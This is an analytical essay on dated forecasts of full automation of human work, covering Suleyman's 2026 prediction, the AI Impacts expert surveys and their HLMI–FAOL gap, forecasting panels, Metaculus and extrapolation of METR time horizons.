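# Dated forecasts of full automation: their evidence, their authors' incentives and their record

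## What a date for full automation claims

A dated forecast states that an event will happen by a given year or within a given period, with or without a probability. People have made dated forecasts about the automation of human work since at least the 1960s, when the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. The predicted event is usually called full automation, which roughly means that machines do, or could do, all the work that people now do for pay. Forecasters differ over nearly every part of that definition.

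Heads of AI companies give dates for full automation in interviews and essays, and investors endorse or dispute these dates. Researchers give dates in surveys. Modelling groups calculate them from trends in, for instance, the length of tasks that AI systems can finish.

The forecast dates are far apart. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would take over most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, that is, in 2027. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper by AI researchers, cites tentative extrapolations according to which machines will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their aggregate forecast, a single probability curve made by averaging the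 curves of many respondents, gives one version of full automation a 50% chance by 2047 and another a 50% chance only by 2116.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the prominent voices on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed", who include several company heads, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over about a decade. The "patient" expect this to take several decades or longer. The "excited", who include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

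Much of the ninety-year gap between these dates comes from differences in what they cover. Suleyman was talking about tasks at a computer, the mid-2028 date concerns one kind of research, and the 2116 date covers every occupation.

### Six things to settle first

To judge a date for full automation, a reader needs to know what event the forecaster means and how much of the world's work it covers. The reader also needs to know whether machines must only be able to do that work or must actually be doing it, and whether they must do it more cheaply than people. The date also depends on the probability attached to it and on the forecaster's assumptions.

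A forecast of full automation may refer to tasks, occupations or jobs. Drafting a contract is a task. Law is an occupation, which combines many tasks. A job is one person's paid post with an employer. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and machines take over the tasks that fill 60% of their hours. The firm then needs only four accountants for the same volume of work. If accounting becomes so cheap that clients order two and a half times as much, the firm keeps all ten. Turning a forecast about tasks into one about jobs therefore requires an assumption about demand. In Tawil's more pessimistic example, four supermarket kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee watches over the kiosks, so employment falls if demand is more or less fixed.

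The best-known definitions come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions date from a 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes that survey, whose respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reprints the instructions for HLMI. Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

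Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet survey respondents consistently put a 50% chance of FAOL more than sixty years after a 50% chance of HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls this surprising and suggests that the gap is a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event. It also notes that respondents saw the FAOL question after a series of questions about particular occupations, and that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind when "tasks" does not. Respondents may also have answered the FAOL question about adoption, despite its wording. Nobody knows how much each of these contributes, but the gap is a reason for caution about such dates, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups from the same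 pool of researchers and got answers decades apart.

Differences in scope are easier to spot, but people still miss them. A forecast may cover all work, only work at a computer, or a single field. According to Tawil, therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers are likely safe for the immediate future even if the case for alarm is right, because robots are hard to build, licensing laws protect some professions, and customers want a human in some roles. Someone who expects AI to do all computer work by 2030 may agree entirely with someone who expects machines to do all work by 2060.

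Feasibility means that machines could do the work, while adoption means that employers have handed it over. A hospital may have software that reads scans as well as its radiologists do and still employ the radiologists for years because of law, habit or liability. Adoption also comes in degrees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development is at level 3, "AI collaborates", or higher. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of that work AI systems complete on their own, with only high-level human supervision, was 26% in August 2026. A journalist could therefore cite the company to support a claim that AI has automated nine tenths of its research, or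 a claim that it has automated a quarter.

Both survey definitions contain the words "more cheaply". Without them, a single costly demonstration would satisfy either definition. If a system drafts a sound contract for $300 of computing, it is cheaper than a lawyer who bills $1,000 for an hour's work on it, but more expensive than a paralegal who does it in an afternoon for $120. Under the cost condition, whether machines have taken over contract drafting therefore depends on who was drafting the contracts before.

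Probability is where most of the trouble starts. "Full automation in 2040" and "a 50% chance of full automation by 2040" look like one forecast, stated with more or less confidence. They are quite different. Take a forecaster who thinks the event has the same chance, p, of happening in every year from 2027 on, so long as it hasn't happened yet. There are fourteen years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2040, so for her to say "50% by 2040" we need

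(1 − p)^14 = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 4.8%.

The chance she gives to the year 2040 itself is (1 − p)^13 × p, or about 2.5%. Her curve passes 10% during 2029 and doesn't reach 90% until 2073. If New Year's Day 2041 comes and people still go to work, she has made no mistake that anyone can point to, since she gave that outcome even odds. Somebody who said "in 2040" is just wrong. (And a third forecaster, nearly certain that the event will fall between 2038 and 2042, could report the same "50% by 2040" as she does.)

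AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. An answer is meaningful only with both the year and the probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the average respondent to the 2016 survey gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138), so a headline writer could pick either date.

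Finally, some forecasts are conditional. In the AI Impacts surveys, only the HLMI questions include the instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The unconditional chance of HLMI also depends on how likely disruption is and how likely HLMI would be if it happened. Suppose a researcher answers 50% by some year, but privately thinks that a war or a ban has a 20% chance of disrupting science before then, and would give HLMI a 10% chance in that case. Her unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. The difference is only eight percentage points here, but it grows with the chance of disruption, which few forecasters state.

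### Suleyman's sentence

Suleyman's forecast of February 2026 is a good test because it is short, famous and close to its date. He co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, left in 2022 to start Inflection AI, and joined Microsoft in March 2024 (Neowin, *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers*). Futurism reported that the Financial Times published the interview on a Wednesday, which by the calendar was 11 February.

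In TechRadar's transcription of the video, he first said he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then turned to "white-collar work, where you're sitting down at a computer", and gave a lawyer, an accountant, a project manager and a marketing person as examples. He forecast that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" and that this would happen "within the next 12 to 18 months".

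He predicted that most tasks in office work done at a computer would be automated. He named four occupations but no country, and didn't say whether he meant most tasks by number or by hours. The two can differ widely. A lawyer may have twenty small clerical tasks that fill one day a week and three large ones that fill the other four.

The sentence could be a claim about feasibility or about adoption. "Human-level performance" describes what a system can do, but "will be fully automated" sounds like a change that has happened in offices. *AI's superintelligence gamble*, a newsletter essay from the week of the interview, said the interviewer should have asked him whether he meant that AI would be theoretically capable of most of this work or that it would actually be doing the work across many businesses.

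Two reports hint that he meant feasibility. According to a third party's summary, Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), he made the forecast while explaining what he calls professional-grade AGI, a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day. Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026) reports that he gave software engineering as an example of a field where the change had already come. He observed that many engineers now rely on AI for most of the code they produce, and that their work has moved towards reviewing, debugging, planning and system architecture. If that counts as "fully automated", people still have a fair amount to do. But these are only hints, and most readers of the quotation never saw them.

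He stated no cost condition, so a system that matched an accountant's work at ten times her salary would satisfy the forecast as worded. He also gave no probability. He begins the passage with "I think" but states the date with an unqualified "will", so a reader can't tell whether he is 60% or 95% sure. The passages that the press quoted contain no other condition either, though the forecast presumably depends on continued growth in training compute. Stellar Moments reports that he expects another thousandfold increase over three years.

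### Two questions the sentence could mean

Resolution criteria are the conditions, set in advance, for judging whether a forecast came true. Suleyman's sentence has none, so anyone who wants to check it must supply them. At least two sets of criteria fit what he said.

- **Capability:** Will an AI system on general sale be able to do more than half of the computer work of US lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff? The judges use a list of tasks that they fixed beforehand and weight each task by the hours it takes up. A task counts if experts who don't know who did the work rate the AI's result at least equal to a practising professional's, and nobody has corrected it.
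- **Handover:** Will US employers report, in a representative survey, that AI now does more than half of the computer work that filled those four occupations' hours in February 2026? A task counts only if no employee does it, redoes it or steers it step by step.

The clock for both starts on 11 February 2026. Twelve months takes it to 11 February 2027 and eighteen months to 11 August 2027. A yes to either question in February 2027 would put Suleyman right at the early end of his range, and a no becomes final only in August. (The handover question would take somewhat longer to answer in practice, as someone has to run the survey.)

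The answers could easily differ. Tawil describes GDPval, a test for which OpenAI's economists picked 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations with a large share of US output. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote and graded the tasks, which took a person seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, as good as or better than the human's 83% of the time. Someone who had written the capability question as "at least equal to professionals on more than half of GDPval" would therefore have had to declare Suleyman right within weeks of the interview. That standard seems too low, because an expert has already decided what a GDPval task consists of, whereas an accountant spends part of her week finding out what the client wants. Still, it is a reasonable reading of "human-level performance on most professional tasks",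 and a defender of the forecast could adopt it.

The handover test is much harder to pass. Anthropic is well placed to hand its research to its own systems, yet its share was 26% in August 2026, on a measure that still allowed high-level supervision. It would be odd if law firms and marketing departments had passed 50% a year later. But Anthropic's share was only 1% in March 2026, and with growth that fast, we can't confidently rule it out.

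Reports of a forecast can also omit its start date. NDTV Profit reported the forecast in May 2026 as "within 12 to 18 months" and left out that Suleyman had made it in February. OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is dated 16 May. A reader who counted from that date would expect the automation between May and November 2027, three months later than Suleyman forecast. A commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noticed that week that the forecast was being reported again and calculated that 9 to 15 months were left.

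### What he said in June

In February, many journalists reported forecasts about automating tasks as forecasts about automating jobs, without noting the change. Fortune (2026) wrote that law-school and MBA graduates had 18 months until they were "out of luck". TechRadar wrote about AI replacing job roles, and Outlook Business wrote about AI automating most white-collar jobs.

On Monday 8 June 2026 Suleyman appeared on Decoder, a podcast of the technology site The Verge, and the interviewer read him the sentence. Roth (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work*, gives his reply. "I said 'tasks' in the quote that you've just said", he answered, and added: "So that does not mean jobs". He called the distinction very important, and explained it this way: "Jobs and roles are the broader category, and tasks are the components of that." (Sam Altman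 of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had softened their own statements about jobs the month before, as Mousicos reports in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (2026).)

Suleyman is right that he said "tasks", and the journalists who wrote "jobs" added an assumption about demand that he hadn't made. CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* (2026) calls the February statement "unambiguous in its sweep". The statement was sweeping, but it left open what would happen to the people who did those tasks, and Suleyman used that ambiguity in June.

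Between February and June he changed the claim as well as the word. In February he predicted that most of a lawyer's tasks, possibly all of them, would be "fully automated" by a certain date. His examples in June were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. These "sub-tasks" would "increasingly" become automated, and the passages Roth quotes give no date. He said the role need not go away, and described a tool that would help people work "faster and more efficiently". The distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't explain the change, because both claims are about tasks and the June one is far weaker. The distinction also matters less as the share of automated tasks rises. If a job is made of its tasks and AI does nearly all of them, the employer has little left to pay a person for, unless new tasks turn up.

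Suleyman's June remarks don't change the capability question or the handover question, because both concern tasks, and their deadlines stay the same. He disowned a different claim, that most office workers would be out of a job by August 2027. Many people took that claim from the newspapers in February, but he never made it, and it would be unfair to count it against him when the date comes.

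## Dates drawn from surveys and forecasting platforms

Suleyman gave no probability or definition with his forecast. Surveys of AI researchers include both and question hundreds or thousands of people, so their dates look more solid than one man's. But the year that newspapers print is one that analysts calculate from the answers, not one that any respondent gave, and some of the analysts' choices can move it by more than a decade.

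### From answers to a year

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. It invites researchers who published in the preceding year at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the rounds since 2023 have covered six venues. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

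Most of them didn't answer. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. That would distort the date if people who expect machines to take over soon were keener to reply than people who find the whole topic silly. AI Impacts tries to prevent this with payments of about $50, many reminders, and an invitation that describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it also looked up who hadn't replied. Women had responded at about two thirds of the overall rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84% of it. Asian-educated researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others do, so full participation would probably bring the date slightly closer. (In 2016 the difference was enormous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers who had studied in Asia put a 50% chance of HLMI 30 years away, and those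 who had studied in North America 74 years away.)

The FAQ also reports that researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction, 5%, as everybody else. This is good evidence that people worried about AI didn't dominate the survey, but it concerns only the answers about risk, and AI enthusiasts could still skew the dates. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

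AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for probabilities in fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half for the years in which the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two wordings produce different answers, although someone with a clear curve in mind would give points on the same curve either way. In 2023 the fixed-year group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2057, and the fixed-probability group put it at 2040. Fixed years had led to later dates in the earlier rounds as well. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives the two equal weight and arrives at 2047.

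Three answers don't make a curve, so for each respondent the analysts fit one from a standard family, the gamma distributions:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years from the survey and F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by then. The number k controls the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. The analysts choose the k and θ that minimize the squared distances from the three answers. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it usually doesn't fit all three answers exactly, though the misses are small. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the view of a researcher who thinks there's a one-in-five chance that the event will never happen.

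Finally, the analysts average all the curves, year by year. Suppose that at the start of 2026 three people estimate the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by the start of 2050. They give 90%, 60% and 10%. The aggregate forecast for 2050 is

(90% + 60% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 53%,

a figure that none of them gave. To get a date, we need their whole curves. Let each person think that the event is equally likely in every year in which it hasn't happened yet (this is the gamma curve with k = 1). Then their own 50% dates fall in 2033, 2044 and 2183, while the average curve passes 50% late in 2046. A headline that says "experts expect full automation in 2046" fits the second person tolerably. The first thinks it will probably have happened thirteen years earlier, and the third thinks it will probably take another 137 years.

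An analyst could also have taken the middle person's date, 2044, or the average of the three dates, 2087. A good reason to average probabilities instead of dates is that one extreme sceptic then has much less effect on the result. If the third person says 1% instead of 10%, the average curve reaches 50% in 2049 instead of 2046, but the average of the dates jumps from 2087 to 2586.

The choice of summary matters less in the real data, at least for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 2061 as the 50% date on the average curve from 2016, but uses its respondents' median answer, 2057, when comparing them with those of another survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

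Curve fitting matters most for the latest dates. In 2023 the average curve reached a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2116, 93 years ahead. When AI Impacts asks for probabilities at set years, it usually goes no further than 50 years ahead. About half of the respondents were asked this way, so the gamma formula supplied their probabilities for all later years. The 2116 date therefore depends partly on how the people who chose the formula expected such curves to continue.

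### Four surveys, two series

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Differences of a year or two in this table are not meaningful, since published dates from the same survey can vary by that much. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) gave the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Similarly, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2136 for the FAOL date from the 2016 survey, two years earlier than the original figure.

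The HLMI date barely moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar date from a separate survey in 2019. Of the 2,652 researchers invited, 524 took part, and their aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every or almost every task by 2060. Then, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out, the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier.

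The four venues AI Impacts added in 2023 don't explain the shift, because respondents from them held much the same opinions as those from the old venues. The shift was also too large to be due to chance. So researchers' answers did change, and their views may have too.

Researchers' dates for particular tasks moved much less than their date for HLMI. Of the 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, such as folding laundry or building a payment site, 32 had also appeared in 2022. The expected dates for those 32 moved earlier by one year on average, and eleven of them moved later. Nearer dates should shift less, but if researchers had worked out their date for "every task" from their views on particular tasks, it would be odd for that date to come thirteen years closer while many of the others stayed put or moved later. The comparison with 2016 is odder still, because fifteen of the eighteen tasks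 whose dates *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares had moved later since then, while HLMI had moved earlier. Many respondents probably answer the HLMI question from a general impression of how AI is going.

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in the series in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents therefore answered before any AI model of 2025 or 2026 had come out. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The dates 2042 and 2098 come from Portfolio's account of the results.

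Portfolio also reports that researchers' predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Both numbers are right, but eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the time that passed between the two forecasts, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

### Why the gap is a problem

Since occupations consist of tasks, the chance of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. But in all four surveys, researchers gave FAOL a much lower chance. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups can't differ much in what they know or believe.

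The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates widens as the probability rises. In 2023, the estimated chance of HLMI reached 10% by 2027 and that of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. At 50%, the gap was 69 years. Respondents to both questions thus allowed for an early arrival, but many of those asked about occupations put much of the probability on a very distant date.

There is an even plainer conflict in the 2016 results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents from North American universities put a 50% chance of machines taking over the job of AI researcher about 124 years away. Their colleagues from the same region, whom AI Impacts had asked about every task there is, said 74. A single occupation can't take fifty years longer than everything. (AI research is also the occupation about which respondents were most reluctant to commit themselves. The question about it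 was the most skipped in 2023, although 90% of those who saw it still answered.)

One of the weaker explanations AI Impacts has offered for its data is that FAOL respondents, who weren't told to assume undisrupted science, might have allowed for wars, bans or economic collapse. To move the 50% date from 2047 to 2116, they would have to think that such a disruption was likely and that it would hold up science for much of the century. A few may believe this, but it seems doubtful that the average machine-learning researcher does.

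The word "occupation" may also call up manual work, where robots lag behind. But AI Impacts asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* sorts the replies into categories. Computer and mathematical jobs came first with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, sports and media with 39. Respondents who had plumbers and builders on their minds would hardly have produced that list. (They did work in computing themselves, and most people find it easy to see why their own job is hard.)

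The list of occupations may itself affect the answers. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that will be automated last, which draws their attention to the word "all". In a simplified case where five occupations are independent and equally likely to be mastered by machines, each needs a probability of about 87% for even odds that machines have mastered all five, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. Respondents who consider the last jobs one by one will notice this and give a later date, while those asked about "every task" without such preparation may think of a typical task and answer too early.

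If this is right, the FAOL date is the more careful of the two. But the calculation overstates the point, because one advance in AI could open up many occupations at once. Some evidence also supports the earlier HLMI date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. That estimate doesn't allow for any acceleration, but it also assumes that researchers can tell how far away human-level performance is, which is most of what a forecast has to establish.

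Some respondents may also have been thinking about adoption. AI Impacts could test some of these explanations by varying the questions, for instance by asking half of the people who get the HLMI question about the occupations first.

For now, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates limits what either can support. Citing only 2042 as the year by which researchers expect machines to match people, or only 2098 to show that there's plenty of time, means choosing one wording over the other (HLMI for 2042, FAOL for 2098). AI Impacts usually leads with HLMI, although in presenting the 2022 results it admitted that this date was "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL questions. Had it pooled the two groups in 2023, the combined chance in 2047 would have been between 38% and 50%, and the 50% date would have been later than 2047. An honest citation of the survey gives both dates, their definitions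 and the year in which researchers answered.

People who cite the surveys sometimes get the definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, correctly gives the gap as more than 69 years, but it defines HLMI as machines that can do most professions at least as well as an average person. That definition comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts deliberately replaced it with a stricter one, under which machines must do everything better and more cheaply than people. Under the older definition, a gap would be easy to explain, because machines could do most professions decades before they could do the last of them.

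### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, repeatedly questions the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), instead of writing to thousands of authors every year or two. It also asks the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outdoes a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

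These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This is a rough estimate because the two medians may come from different people. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which must be some time after 2050. The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore too strong even for the median expert.

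The panel's date is also eight years later than the newest HLMI date, although HLMI includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery and the panel's definition excludes it. The LEAP experts also answered more than a year after the AI Impacts respondents, when AI systems were better. The two surveys had different respondents, and one used medians while the other averaged curves. Still, the later date for the easier event is a reason not to trust either date to within a decade.

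The same experts gave a much earlier date for a benchmark. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. The experts evidently expect about twenty years between a machine that reliably does a programmer's day of work and one that outperforms leading professionals in every desk job. A forecaster who expects the first to lead quickly to the second will get a far earlier date for the second from the same benchmark.

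For the 80% figure, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that most of its panelists will agree that AGI has arrived. This avoids a long dispute over definitions, but it makes the 80% a forecast of the panel's future opinion, and the institute has already had trouble with a question of this kind. For an earlier report, it asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely mirrored a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert said 23%, and the institute published this share as the probability of the scenario. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later changed the report and its announcement to match the original question. The commenter gives much of the credit for the change to a critic who writes as titotal.

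The distinction matters because two experts can both answer 23% and disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panelist says so, and that otherwise none will. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate, but also that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid, because the scenarios are vague and panelists only have to choose the nearest one. The institute's correction was therefore right, and it makes the old result weaker evidence of how fast experts think AI will progress.

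### People who already expect it, and people who like to bet

A February 2026 survey asked attendees at a summit on existential risk, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety, about the automation of more than 90% of roles rather than all of them. This lower threshold leaves out the last jobs to be automated, which may be the reason FAOL's dates are so late. If machines could do 95% of jobs by 2040 and the rest only in 2100, the survey's threshold would be met by 2040 and FAOL in 2100.

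The difference between these answers and those of AI Impacts can't be credited to the wording alone, because the participants differ at least as much as the question. Summit participants are self-selected, since they attend largely because they think powerful AI may come soon, and the published answers come only from the 59 who agreed to share theirs. They also tend to read the same forecasts and know each other, so close agreement among their dates may reflect how much they talk and doesn't make the dates more precise. To measure the effect of the 90% threshold, someone would have to randomly split one group in half and give each half a different wording.

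Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts, gives earlier dates than any of the large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites Metaculus's median date for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800. The main date for AGI therefore appears to have moved about a year later since 2025, while AI systems improved very quickly.

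Metaculus has two advantages over a survey. Forecasters can update their forecasts the day a new model comes out, and the site scores them when a question closes, which gives them some reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for a question that may stay open until 2032 or longer. People also choose which questions to answer, so those who find AGI exciting are surely overrepresented.

Neither of Metaculus's dates is for full automation. To count as the first general system, a machine must pass as human in a long conversation with suspicious judges and assemble a model car from instructions, among other tests. The criteria don't include doing any occupation or being cheaper than a worker. A Metaculus forecaster could expect this system in 2032 and still agree with the researchers who put full automation of labor (FAOL) at 2098, if she thinks it will take a long time to get from passing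 those tests to doing every job.

### What the dates are evidence of

A survey with a stable method is good evidence of what its respondents believe and how their beliefs change. The AI Impacts results, for example, refute two common claims: that AI researchers agree that full automation will arrive within a few years, and that they regard it as science fiction.

AI researchers seem not to realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Only 10% said "a lot", though individual forecasts ran from a few years to beyond the end of the century. The uncertainty band around the average curve is a misleading guide to this disagreement. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attributes to the larger sample. A larger sample gives a more precise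 estimate of what the average researcher thinks without improving our knowledge of when machines will be able to do all the work.

The case that the respondents know something about the date is weak. They are experts in building AI systems, but few have any practice in forecasting, and most spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey. In 2016, researchers with many citations or long careers did not give different dates from the rest. If experience in the field helped people judge how far away HLMI is, we might expect veterans' dates to differ from newcomers'. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and says readers should treat them as rough estimates.

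Large numbers help less than one might hope. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, which then cancel out. But AI researchers follow the same news, and thousands of them can be wrong in the same direction, as they must have been in 2022 if the dates they gave in 2023 were right. (They may of course have been right the first time.)

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did, and considers why AI experts might do better. One reason it gives is that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and AI experts could use such regularity in their predictions. But if that regularity makes a forecast good, a forecaster can measure the trend and extend it without asking the experts for a date.

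## Dates calculated from trends and models

The trend forecasters extend most often is the growth of METR's time horizons. Others compare AI's computing power with the human brain's, or model how AI will speed up the research that improves it. A reader can redo the arithmetic behind such a date, but not behind a survey answer. But each method needs at least one number that no one has measured, and the date often depends more on that number than on the data.

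### Extending the time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, these come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, though for some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

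P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it. The number k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the chance is 50%.

A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent works for two hours on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

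*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for the years since 2024. Many forecasters use a value between these, four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also gives as the possible pace in 2024.

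To turn a doubling time into a date, we need a starting point and a finishing line. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Let the finishing line be 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. Then

2,000 / 16 = 125 ≈ 2^7,

so the time horizon has to double about seven times. At 89 days per doubling this takes 20 months, at four months it takes 28 months, and at 196 days it takes 45 months. The table gives the resulting dates, together with those for two other finishing lines.

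| Doubling time | A year of work, 50% success | A year of work, 80% success | Ten years of work, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | April 2029 | August 2029 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | March 2031 | September 2031 |

The 80% column assumes that a system's 80% time horizon is a fifth of its 50% time horizon, which adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings. Requiring ten years of work instead of one adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings. The same chart therefore supports any date from late 2027 to late 2031, and a forecaster who prefers either end can reach it without an arithmetic error.

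The forecast date for year-long tasks depends on whether a year is counted in clock hours or working hours. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, assumes that horizons double every seven months, and arrives at year-long tasks in 2031. That date fits a year of 8,760 clock hours. With 2,000 working hours, the same calculation gives mid-2030.

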